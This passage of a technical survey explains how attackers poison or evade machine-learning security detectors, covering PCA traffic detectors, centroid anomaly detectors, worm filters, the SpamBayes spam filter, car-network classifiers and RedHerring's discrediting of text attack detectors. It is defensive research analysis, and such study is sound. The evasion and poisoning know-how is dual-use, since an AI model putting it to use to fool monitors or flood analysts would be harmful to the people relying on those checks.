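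Broad damage can also be hard to see in a summary score. In one of Hossain and Moriano's tests, the decision tree raised 99 false alarms on unaltered messages and 440 on altered ones, but the reported F1 fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. That score must give considerable weight to the benign class, because 440 false alarms would put F1 for the malicious class at about 0.96 even if the tree caught all 5,493 malicious messages in the recording. For most of their results, they report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts and runs from −1 for a detector that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one. It is a better guide to broad damage. The random attack on the company lowers it from 0.27 to 0.08, while hiding one event lowers it only from 0.272 to 0.270.

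An overall score can also fall by much less than performance on particular classes, even without an attacker. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) compressed a detector that sorts traffic into 34 types so that it would fit on small devices. Its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, but the average F1 across the types halved, and performance on half of the types became materially worse.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between the two kinds of error, because their denominators differ. Hossain and Moriano divide false alarms by the number of altered benign messages, and misses by the number of altered malicious ones. A success rate of 1.8% meant 746 false alarms for a neural network in one test and 273 misses for the decision tree in another. The neural network also missed 100% of the altered malicious messages, but there were only six.

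These rates include errors that the detector would have made without the attack. The neural network had already missed all 88 malicious messages in the unaltered recording, so its 100% miss rate is no evidence that the alterations hid anything. It had raised no false alarms on the unaltered messages, so its 1.8% false alarm rate is the more worrying result. The decision tree had also missed 273 malicious messages before anyone altered them. To estimate the harm from an attack, an operator needs to know how many errors of each kind it added and how much harm each error does.

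### When the assumptions fail

False alarms often have a common cause, such as a faulty server that sets off many at once. If they came in batches of 50, the standard deviation of the company's daily alerts would be about 220 instead of 32, and a single hidden event would be even harder to notice.

Dependence among malicious events matters more to the intruder. Suppose his intrusion leaves ten events, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each. If he hides only one, the detector will almost certainly catch at least one of the other nine, so he has to hide all ten. That lowers expected alerts by 9, still less than a third of the ordinary standard deviation. Hiding all ten may be easier than it sounds, because events from one intrusion can resemble each other and a single trick might hide them all.

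Random errors can also come in groups. If an attack causes errors on a random 1% of events, it has almost no chance of hiding every event of a ten-event intrusion. If it instead causes errors on every event from a random 1% of machines, an intrusion confined to one machine has a 1% chance of being missed completely. The expected numbers of false alarms and misses are the same in both cases if the machines produce similar traffic.

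The attacker partly controls the base rate, because he decides how often to attack. If the company's malicious events fell from 100 a day to 10, the detector's two error rates would stay the same, but its precision would drop from 8% to 0.9%, almost as low as under the random 1% attack.

Cárdenas and Baras analyse this as a game with a much poorer detector, which catches 75% of attacks and wrongly flags half of benign events. The operator tries to minimise wrong decisions, and the attacker chooses the base rate to maximise them. If the operator trusts every verdict, the attacker's best choice is never to attack, and the operator is wrong half the time. If the operator ignores every alert, the attacker should make every event an attack. The operator's best strategy is to trust the detector four-fifths of the time, at random, and otherwise assume nothing is wrong. The probability of error is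 then 40% whatever base rate the attacker chooses.

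## How do attackers make a detector miss events?

An attacker who wants to hide an event can either disguise it or poison the training data beforehand. Poisoning takes longer, but it suits an attacker who can't disguise the event. For example, a denial-of-service attack has to send a lot of traffic, so the attacker can't disguise it from detectors that measure only traffic volume.

### Poisoning a traffic detector

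In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector of this kind. The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between an internet provider's main sites. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another. The detector measures only the total load on each link, where many flows mix.

Lakhina and colleagues had designed the detector around the observation that the loads on different links tend to vary together in a few patterns. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds these patterns. The first component is the direction in which the measurements vary most. Each later component is at right angles to the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Four components captured most of the variance on the network in this study. Together they span the "normal subspace",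 and the detector splits each new measurement into two parts:

link loads = part inside the normal subspace + residual

The detector flags the measurement if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A surge in one flow usually leaves a large residual because it doesn't fit the normal patterns.

PCA chooses the components by variance alone, which an attacker can exploit. Before the real attack, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow he intends to use. If the amount of chaff fluctuates enough, that flow becomes one of the main sources of variance and the normal subspace turns towards it. A later surge in the same flow then lies mostly inside the subspace and leaves only a small residual.

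A made-up network with two links shows the size of the effect. Suppose the load on each link has a variance of 50 and the two loads have a covariance of 40. With one principal component, the normal direction is the diagonal, along which both loads change equally, and the residual has a variance of 10. A surge on the first link alone is at 45 degrees to the diagonal, so about 71% of its size appears in the residual. If the detector flags residuals of more than three standard deviations, it catches surges above about 13 units.

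Now the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 60 to the first link, independently of the existing load. The normal direction turns to 27 degrees from that link, so only 45% of a surge appears in the residual. The chaff also triples the variance of the residual, to 30, which raises the threshold. The detector misses surges of up to about 37 units, 2.7 times as large as before.

### What the attacker needs to know

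Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add traffic but not delay or delete anyone else's. They also ruled out false load reports, because inconsistencies with neighbouring sites might expose him. Within these limits, they compared three levels of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic. He adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- A locally informed attacker knows the current load on the link where his chaff enters the network. He adds chaff only when the load is above a chosen level, usually the average, and adds more the further above it the load is.
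- A globally informed attacker knows the load on every link, including future loads, and can add chaff anywhere. He chooses the chaff that will hide the largest possible attack, subject to a limit on the total amount.

The locally informed attacker uses this rule when the load is above average, where θ sets the strength of the poisoning:

chaff = (current load − average load)^θ

Sending chaff when traffic is already high raises the peaks and leaves the quiet periods unchanged, so it generally adds more variance than sending the same volume at random times. Rubinstein and colleagues considered global knowledge unrealistic but included it to find the most damage this kind of poisoning could do.

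Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had published the first results a year earlier, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They tested the attack on data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. The data had 2,016 measurements a week for each of 54 links, one every five minutes. They trained the detector on one week of data and tested it on denial-of-service attacks in the next. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. A locally informed attacker could double this rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along his flow, and raise it to 24% by adding 10%. Random chaff worked less well. Keeping more than four principal components did not protect the detector.

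In a 2011 account of the work, Huang and colleagues give slightly different figures for the locally informed attacker: 10% more traffic raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28%. In both accounts the detector still caught about three-quarters of the attacks, so the added traffic made evasion much more likely but still unreliable. A long attack also gives the detector several chances to catch it. If the detector missed each five-minute measurement independently with a probability of 28%, a 15-minute attack would escape completely only about 2% of the time. The misses are probably far from independent, though, because the same distorted subspace applies to every measurement.

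### Poisoning a little more each week

Normal traffic changes, so operators retrain such a detector regularly, in this case every week. Before retraining, they remove the measurements that the current detector flagged. This limits an attacker who adds a lot of chaff at once, because the detector may flag the chaff, which would keep it out of the next week's training data.

An attacker can start with a little chaff and increase it each week. The detector retrains on the chaff it accepted, so each new model accepts slightly more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. In the 2008 tests, increasing the traffic volume by 5% each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

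Huang and colleagues report schedules in which the chaff grows by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly raised the miss rate within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. The chaff doubles in about five weeks at 15% a week but takes about 70 weeks at 1%, which may be too long for an attacker with a deadline.

These figures are dated and describe one early detector on one network. But any detector that learns from live traffic and uses its own classifications to clean its training data can drift in this way, whether or not it uses PCA.

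### Did other flows suffer?

The miss rates above are for attacks on the flow that the attacker had poisoned, so they don't measure how well the detector would have caught an attack on a different flow.

The made-up network suggests that poisoning one flow would also weaken detection on others. Poisoning the first link turns the normal direction away from the second, so a surge on the second link leaves a larger residual than before. But the threshold also rises, which more than offsets the larger residual, and the smallest surge that the detector catches on the second link increases from about 13 units to 18. Most of the damage is still to detection on the link the attacker targeted, and the unintended effect on the second link is the collateral damage that Suciu and colleagues describe.

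In a real network, detection would probably degrade more on flows that share links with the poisoned one than on distant flows. Rubinstein and colleagues also found in 2009 that poisoning disrupted the balance between misses and false alarms, and that with moderate amounts of chaff the detector's performance began to approach random guessing. The attack is targeted because the attacker wants to hide surges in one flow, but heavy poisoning can make the detector visibly worse.

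### A detector that is harder to turn

ANTIDOTE, the replacement they built, still finds the main directions of variation, but it measures variation by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the measurements from their median, so a few extreme values barely affect it. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 30, the variance rises to about 68, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

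ANTIDOTE also calculates the threshold from a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution used by the original detector. The real residuals included more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

On unpoisoned data, ANTIDOTE missed about as many events and raised about as many false alarms as the original detector. On poisoned data it did much better, keeping the attacker's chance of evasion lower and rejecting more of the contaminated training data. It protected nearly all flows, and its advantage grew with the amount of chaff. But a median resists distortion only while most of the measurements are sound, so an attacker who can alter more than half of them could still shift it.

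### How far can an attacker move "normal"?

The PCA experiments measured success for particular amounts of chaff but didn't establish a limit. Kloft and Laskov proved limits for a simpler detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). This detector represents normal behaviour by a single point, the average of its training data, and flags any event more than a fixed radius r from this centre. It adds each event it accepts to its training data and recalculates the centre.

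The attacker wants the detector to accept one event that lies outside the radius. His best move at each step is to send an event on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the one he wants to hide. The detector accepts it and the centre shifts slightly. He repeats this until the chosen event falls inside the radius. Kloft and Laskov measure his progress in radii:

D = distance the centre has moved towards the chosen event ÷ r

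Suppose the detector begins with n training events and the attacker injects i more. If the detector never discards anything, each new event counts for less than the last, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had found this reassuring result in 2006. But a detector that keeps everything also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate change, so practical detectors keep a fixed number of events. If each new event replaces the average of the stored ones, the attacker's progress never slows:

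D = i/n

With 1,000 training events, he would need about this many injected events:

| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The top row matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real exploits (inputs that take advantage of software flaws) against ordinary web requests, and none lay more than about 0.18 radii outside the boundary, a distance at which unlimited memory hardly slows the attacker.

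Another rule discards the stored event most similar to each new one, which should keep the training data varied. In simulations, the attacker's progress against this rule was still linear, and in data with many dimensions it was even faster than against the simple rule. On real web traffic, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the original training events, depending on the exploit.

### Limits on the attacker's share

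These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Usually he supplies only a share, ν, and other people's normal events pull the centre back. When the centre has moved a distance D, an attack event pushes it forward by 1/n on average and a normal event pulls it back by D/n. The two effects balance when

ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

The centre's expected position never passes this point, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by 0.25. Random variation around the expected position shrinks as the detector's memory grows. If the chosen event lies well beyond the limit, prolonging the attack won't make the detector miss it, whereas an attacker with full control in the fixed-window case could succeed by sending enough events.

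The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal event. In fact, as the centre moves, some normal events on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe state if its false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

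D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a limit of 0.5% on false positives, this gives 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The safeguard works because hiding one event by moving the centre tends to cause false alarms elsewhere. A targeted attack on this detector can therefore be visible in the overall error rates, even though the hidden event itself barely changes them.

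Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In simulation, the attack succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5% for the easiest exploit to hide. For the hardest, it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

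They concluded that 0.5% was a reasonable limit on false positives in their setting, where the detector started at about 0.1%. The imaginary company's detector also starts at 0.1%, but at 0.5% it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, four times as many as the analysts can examine. The company would therefore want to stop the learning process much earlier.

The guarantee also requires that the detector start with clean data and a fixed radius, and that normal behaviour stay centred on the same point. If normal behaviour drifts towards the chosen event on its own, the attacker needs less data. However, Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the detector exactly and can place his events anywhere in the mathematical space that represents them. An attacker using real web requests may not be able to place them so freely.

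### When any miss will do

An attacker who will accept any of the 20 exploits can choose the easiest and needs 5.5% of the data, while one who must use the hardest needs nearly three times that share. If the same shares applied to the imaginary company, the first attacker would have to add about 58,000 events a day to its million normal events, and the second about 179,000.

Newsome and colleagues' red herring attack on Polygraph shows that poisoning may take little effort when the attacker doesn't care which copy of a worm gets through. Worms can change their appearance from copy to copy, so part of Polygraph looked for features that appeared in every malicious sample, and flagged traffic only if it contained all of them. Suppose a worm always contains features A and B, and the attacker adds the irrelevant features C and D to the early copies. Polygraph learns to require all four, and misses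 every later copy that leaves out C or D.

Rubinstein and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the learner treats accidental features of its samples as essential. Their own attack instead exploits PCA's exclusive reliance on variance. It requires the attacker to add chaff to his chosen flow for at least a week, and the chaff has to affect the detector despite everyone else's traffic. Adding decoy features takes less effort because they travel inside copies of the worm that the attacker was sending anyway. They also make the learned rule stricter, so the attack causes no extra false alarms that might reveal it.

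The advantage may not last. If the defenders capture a copy of the worm without the decoys and retrain on it, the learner can drop C and D from its rule, but the worm may have spread by then.

The name can mislead, because Kloft and Laskov use "red herring" for junk data that causes false alarms, which is nearly the opposite attack.

An attacker who can vary his own events may not need to poison the training data. Huang and colleagues note that most known attacks by real spammers leave the filter unchanged and instead disguise suspicious words or add harmless ones. Fogla and Lee's polymorphic blending attack takes a similar approach against network anomaly detectors. It encrypts hostile traffic so that its statistics resemble those of normal traffic. Some detectors describe traffic by how often short sequences of bytes occur. Matching such a profile exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known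 method solves every case quickly, but Kloft and Laskov write that approximations are good enough in practice, at least when the sequences are very short.

Test-time attacks of this kind leave the detector unchanged, so they don't affect how it classifies other events and leave no trace in the training data. An attacker can therefore use them either to hide a specific event or to find any event the detector will miss, as long as the disguised event still achieves its purpose. A flood of traffic, for example, no longer works if it is made small enough to look normal, so the attacker might prefer to poison a detector that monitors traffic volume.

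### Predictable blind spots

A defender can also create weak spots by compressing a detector. Biswas pruned his neural network, which sorts traffic into 34 types, by setting 80% of the weights in every layer to zero. The first layer kept only 38 of its 192 weights, and nearly half of its filters no longer received any input. The pruned detector almost always misclassified some attack types that the full one usually recognised.

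Biswas then tested whether an attacker could predict these blind spots without access to the detector. He trained five versions of the detector and let the attacker study three, repeating the test for all ten possible sets of three. The attacker knew how the defender had pruned the other two but never saw them. The attacker picked the attack types that his own full models classified correctly at least half the time and his pruned models classified correctly less than a fifth of the time.

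The predictions carried over. Between one and five types qualified each time, and one of them, a way of intercepting traffic on a local network, qualified in all ten. On traffic of the chosen types, the unseen detectors behaved as follows:

| | Wrong type | Wrong family of attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 47.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Pruned equally in every layer | 72.4% | 47.7% | 17.8% |
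| Pruned except in the first layer | 49.6% | 27.3% | 19.9% |

"Wrong type" includes attacks labelled benign. The pruned detector gave the wrong type much more often, but it did not label more of the attacks benign. An attacker could therefore predict which attacks it would misname, and perhaps send analysts looking for the wrong thing, but pruning would not help the attacker avoid an alert. These extra errors would not count as misses in a detector that only decides whether to flag an event. Over all attack traffic, pruning reduced the share labelled benign from 4.35% to 0.88%, but it also caused many more false alarms.

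The ten combinations reuse the same five models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent tests. Even without pruning, the full detector labelled about 19% of the chosen traffic benign, compared with about 4% of attack traffic in general. The comparison is rough because the general figure is weighted towards the most common attacks. Still, an attacker could probably evade detection considerably more often by choosing a type of attack that detectors tend to miss.

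## How do attackers make a detector raise false alarms?

An attacker can cause false alarms by poisoning the training data until benign events look hostile, or by giving an unaltered detector harmless inputs that it will wrongly flag. In the clearest poisoning experiments, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008). They tried both an indiscriminate and a targeted attack, so the two can be compared on the same learner.

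### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns from messages that already carry a label, spam or legitimate. It gives each word a score between 0 (seen only in legitimate mail) and 1 (seen only in spam):

raw word score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

If a word has appeared in only a few training messages, the filter pulls its score towards a fixed starting value. To classify a new message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into a message score. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

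The attacker sends messages that the filter will later train on as spam. Nelson and colleagues assumed that he can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation retrains the filter regularly, such as every week, on all the mail its users receive. Careful labelling doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's messages really are spam.

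Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The attacker adds 101 messages, about 1% of the new total, and each contains the same three words. Leaving out the adjustment for rare words, their scores change as follows:

| Messages that already contained the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 legitimate, no spam | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 50 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 |
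| 2,500 legitimate, 1,000 spam | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but Huang and colleagues point out that they are also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked. If the attacker leaves a word out of his messages, its score falls very slightly, because a smaller share of spam then contains it. The score of the word in the middle row would fall from 0.091 to 0.089.

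### Blocking all mail or one message

The indiscriminate version is called the dictionary attack. Each attack message contains a very large vocabulary, so the spam score of nearly every word rises and legitimate mail starts to look like spam. The targeted version is called the focused attack, and it uses only words that the attacker expects in one particular legitimate message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. He sends spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees.

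In both attacks, the attacker has to choose which words to put in his messages. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The attacker therefore loses nothing by including more words. If he knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best choice is a dictionary attack, which includes every possible word. If he knows the target message exactly, he can use a focused attack, which needs only the words in that message. A dictionary attack might block the rival's bid too, but the focused attack needs much shorter messages and can leave the rest of the victim's mail alone.

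The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly built around the archive of the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They filled the attack messages with 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

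The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message was very long. At 2%, or 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

The focused attack experiment used an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. With 300 attack messages and an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the size of this attack as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

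Barreno and colleagues later reported both attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1%, or roughly ten messages:

| Attack | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Dictionary attack, English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
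| Focused attack, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Focused attack, 30% guessed | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused attack, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused attack, 90% guessed | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Focused attack, 100% guessed | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The dictionary rows cover legitimate mail in general, while the focused rows cover only the target messages. An attacker who knows half the words in one message can therefore block it more reliably than a Usenet dictionary blocks the average message. The focused attack seems to have little effect on other mail, because a screening test that measured each message's effect on a sample of mail caught every dictionary message but at most a quarter of the focused ones.

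The focused attack worked much better here than in the earlier test with 100 messages. The smaller inbox may be part of the reason, since most of its words have appeared in only a few messages, so their scores change easily.

The "unsure" column matters because some mail programs leave messages with that label in the inbox and others move them to a separate folder. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad for the user as a false positive, because a filter that labels everything "unsure" saves no time.

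The dictionary attacks also increased the share of spam that the filter labelled correctly, from 80% to at least 98%. Poisoning had raised the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, which is much like lowering the threshold. A spammer can still benefit, because users who lose too much legitimate mail may switch the filter off or search through their spam folders, and either way they will see his advertisements.

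### What carries over to anomaly detection

Some of these findings should apply to any detector that retrains on data from outsiders. A small share of poisoned data can do a lot of damage, features that are rare in the training data are the easiest to distort, and an attacker who knows the target well can keep the damage narrow.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes does not carry over easily to anomaly detection. SpamBayes learns from examples of both classes, and the attack works by putting innocent words into the spam class. Many anomaly detectors have no malicious class to contaminate, and adding events to their benign training data tends to cause misses. An attacker could still cause false alarms indirectly by pulling the model of normal behaviour away from other people's events. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, for example, moving the centre of the accepted region left some benign events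 outside it. An attack more like the dictionary attack would become possible if the operator also trained the detector on events that analysts had confirmed as malicious.

An attacker also needs a much lower false-positive rate to overwhelm the imaginary company's analysts than to make a spam filter unusable. Barreno and colleagues consider a spam filter unusable once it loses 10% of legitimate mail, while the analysts fall behind at a false-positive rate of just over 0.11%. If the rate reached 36%, as in the Usenet attack, they would get about 360,000 false alarms a day.

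A false alarm from a spam filter directly harms the recipient, because most users rarely open the spam folder. A false alarm from an intrusion detector may take only a minute of an analyst's time, unless the system responds automatically. The worm filters of the early 2000s blocked traffic automatically, which made them attractive targets for this kind of attack.

### Turning a worm filter against legitimate traffic

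Polygraph, the detector for worms that change their appearance, had more than one learner. One required every feature that its worm samples had in common, so decoy features made it miss later copies. Another resembled a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Newsome, Karp and Song devised the correlated outlier attack against this learner in *Paragraph* (2006).

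The attacker again adds irrelevant features to the worm samples from which Polygraph learns, but this time he chooses features that also occur in ordinary traffic. The second learner counts each of these features as evidence of a worm, so the filter can block benign traffic that contains enough of them to cross the threshold. In the first learner, adding irrelevant features causes misses instead.

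Raising the threshold doesn't easily solve the problem. Newsome and colleagues describe a wider group of "inseparability attacks", in which the worm samples share so many features with innocent traffic that no classifier can keep both misses and false alarms low. Their attacks work even if every training sample is correctly labeled. Nelson and colleagues wrote that Newsome's group had not evaluated the correlated outlier attack against a real system, although *Paragraph* does report simulations and implementations of its attacks on Polygraph's algorithms. Nelson's group also noted that several of the attack's assumptions don't hold for SpamBayes, which uses signs of both legitimate mail and spam.

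The allergy attack, which made Autograph block legitimate requests, relies on a wrong label instead. Kim and Karp (2004) designed Autograph to find the byte patterns of new worms automatically, because an intrusion detector on one network cannot stop a new worm alone.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) introduced an attack in which Autograph labels harmless requests as worm traffic only because they come from a machine that seems infected. Barreno and colleagues add that Chung and Mok later showed how easily an attacker can imitate some of the parts of web requests that detectors use as features.

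To keep harmless requests from being mislabelled as worm samples, Newsome and colleagues suggest monitoring the receiving computer to see whether a sample exploits its software. This test for infection would be more reliable, but it would not stop the correlated outlier attack, whose samples come from a real worm.

The allergy attack needs very few false alarms to succeed, so it barely changes the overall false-positive rate. The same is true of an attack that gets a single customer's events flagged. If the rule blocks traffic without reporting each case, the analysts see no extra alerts.

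### Altering messages inside a car

By 2010, Barreno and colleagues had found few test-time attacks that caused false alarms in the learning part of a system. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training usually has easier ways to do it. More recent work has tested what test-time false-alarm attacks can achieve.

Hossain and Moriano measured induced false alarms separately from induced misses in their study of car networks. Their data came from a real vehicle on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. They used 1,551,508 messages, of which 3.2% were malicious. Some malicious messages were random, while others reported a false speed or engine temperature or switched the reversing light on or off. Each message carries up to eight bytes of data, and the detectors judged each message separately, using only those bytes.

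They tested a neural network and four models built from decision trees: a single tree, a random forest, extra trees (a more strongly randomised forest) and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They trained the models on 70% of the messages and tested them on the rest. Before any alteration, the neural network raised 384 false alarms on 450,554 benign test messages, compared with 929 to 966 for the tree models. But the network missed about 25% of the malicious messages, while the tree models missed about 11%.

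Each byte has a value from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change it by at most 1 or at most 5. He could not change a message's length or identifier, because the car's control units would reject unexpected values there. He also knew the neural network completely, so he could calculate how a small change in each byte would affect the network's error. Hossain and Moriano tried one method that makes the whole change in a single step and two that take many smaller steps. They then gave the same altered messages to the tree models.

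The strongest method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps from a random starting point. The results below show its effect with changes of up to 5 per byte. The ranges cover all five models, and the rates before alteration are the reported counts divided by the number of messages.

| Recorded attack | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
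| Random messages | About 0.02% | 0.1–0.5% | 0–2% | 0–51% |
| False engine temperature | 0–0.03% | 0–1.8% | 30–100% | 67–100% |
| False speed | 0.05–0.20% | 0.1–0.8% | 3–25% | 19–53% |
| Reversing light off | Up to 0.01% | 0–0.4% | 43–63% | 86–99.7% |
| Reversing light on | 0.15–0.40% | 0.3–1.4% | 2–11% | 46–95% |
| Several related signals | 0.06–0.18% | 0–0.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

The attacker was much better at causing misses than false alarms. False alarms never exceeded 1.8% of the altered benign messages, and in a few cases the alterations reduced them. For example, when the recorded attack was a false speed, the extra-trees model's false alarms fell from 1,026 to 283. One possible explanation is that the injected messages repeated a few unusual values, and the models learned to recognise almost exactly those values. A small change would then be enough to hide a malicious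 message but would rarely make a benign one match.

False alarms can do harm even at these low percentages. With the reversing light on, the single decision tree's false-positive rate rose roughly fourfold. Hossain and Moriano cite work by Aloraini and colleagues in which similar alterations reliably caused false alarms across several models, so the resistance they found may not be general.

Hossain and Moriano rate extra trees as the best compromise because it was usually less prone to induced misses than the other tree models. However, it missed 99.7% of the altered messages that switched the reversing light off. Weaker alterations, made with simpler methods, left about 44% undetected, barely more than the 43% or so of original messages that the model already missed.

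It is also unclear how many of the missed messages were successful attacks, because Hossain and Moriano do not claim that an altered message keeps its original meaning. A malicious message that escapes detection may no longer have the effect the attacker wanted, and an altered benign message may have become dangerous, in which case flagging it would be correct. For the attack on several related signals, no altered malicious messages met the validity rules, so the missing results are not evidence that the detectors can resist it.

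It is hard to cause false alarms by making small changes to existing messages. Attackers have more freedom when they design their own harmless traffic, as Ahsan and Liu did for industrial networks.

### Making a detector look unreliable

Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested a similar idea on text. Websites use classifiers to identify content such as hate speech, and people sometimes reword their posts to get past them. A second system, the attack detector, looks for signs of such rewording and sends suspicious posts to a human moderator. The attacker wants the detector to flag his post while the classifier still labels it correctly. The moderator then sees a warning about an attack that apparently had no effect, and may conclude that the detector doesn't work.

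RedHerring adds words to a text instead of replacing them, because the text has to keep its meaning. It finds the words that matter most to the classifier and uses a language model to suggest words that might fit beside them. It then looks for an addition that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's output. The attacker doesn't need to know how either system works internally, but must be able to send many texts to both and see the confidence scores they return.

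Rusert tried the attack on three detectors:

- WDR removes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's output.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence falls by more than a set amount.
- UAPAD applies a small universal perturbation to the text's numerical representation and flags the text if the classifier changes its answer.

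The main tests used up to 1,000 texts from each of four collections, one of news articles and three of film reviews. On average, the attack lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points for the detectors WDR and UAPAD, and by 62 for FGWS. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, because the attack rejected additions that would have made the classifiers fail.

In one test on news articles, FGWS wrongly flagged 18.1% of texts before the attack and 68.5% after it. For 673 of the 1,000 altered texts, the detector raised an alarm even though the classifier was right, which is what the attacker wants. The 50.4% listed for this test in Rusert's table of false-positive rates is the increase caused by the attack, not the final rate.

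Even on unaltered texts, these detectors had false-positive rates of about 8% to 51%, so the best would be unusable on the imaginary company's network. The attack worked best on short texts, where one extra word is a larger change. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points on the two collections whose texts averaged about 20 words, compared with 37 points on the others.

Rusert also attacked the detectors without trying to keep the classifier's answer correct. The detectors did about as badly as before, but the classifiers became less accurate. Keeping the classifier correct therefore weakened the attack on the detectors only slightly, and it removed the classification errors that would have justified an alarm.

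To find out how people would react, Rusert showed three annotators 120 texts, with the labels from the classifier and the detector, and asked whether each text was part of an attack. Their majority vote agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack on the classifier and 41% of RedHerring texts. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The study measured their judgement of single texts, not whether moderators gradually lose trust in a detector or stop using it.

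It is debatable whether these alarms are false, because the attacker did alter the text and a detector that looks for alterations is technically right to flag it. Rusert counts them as false because the alteration did not fool the classifier. This fits the rule of classifying an attacker's harmless events by their effect, but a moderator who wants to know about every attempted manipulation might prefer to see the alerts.

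RedHerring causes false alarms without changing the trained detector, so the number of extra alarms depends on how much the attacker posts. The older red herring attack on Polygraph has a similar name but poisons the training data to cause misses.

### Flooding a system that works as designed

An attacker can overload the recipients of alerts without misleading a learned model. In March 2001, the FBI warned about Stick, a then-unreleased program for doing this. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) describes how Stick and a similar tool, Snot, attacked signature-based systems such as Snort, a free intrusion detector whose rules anyone could read. The tools generated traffic that matched the rules, and each match raised an alert. They could also randomize details such as the source address, which made the flood difficult to block.

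The rules worked correctly. If a rule flags packets with a certain sequence of bytes, a packet containing that sequence should trigger it, even if the packet cannot harm the computer that receives it. A Stick flood leaves the detector's rules unchanged, whereas in the allergy attack Autograph learns a bad rule that then blocks other people's traffic.

Tedesco and Aickelin list three possible effects of a flood of false alerts: the sensor may run out of storage, it may lose alerts or stop working because it cannot send them fast enough, and the analyst may be unable to find the real attacks among the false ones. An intruder can therefore use a flood to hide an attack that the detector has correctly flagged.

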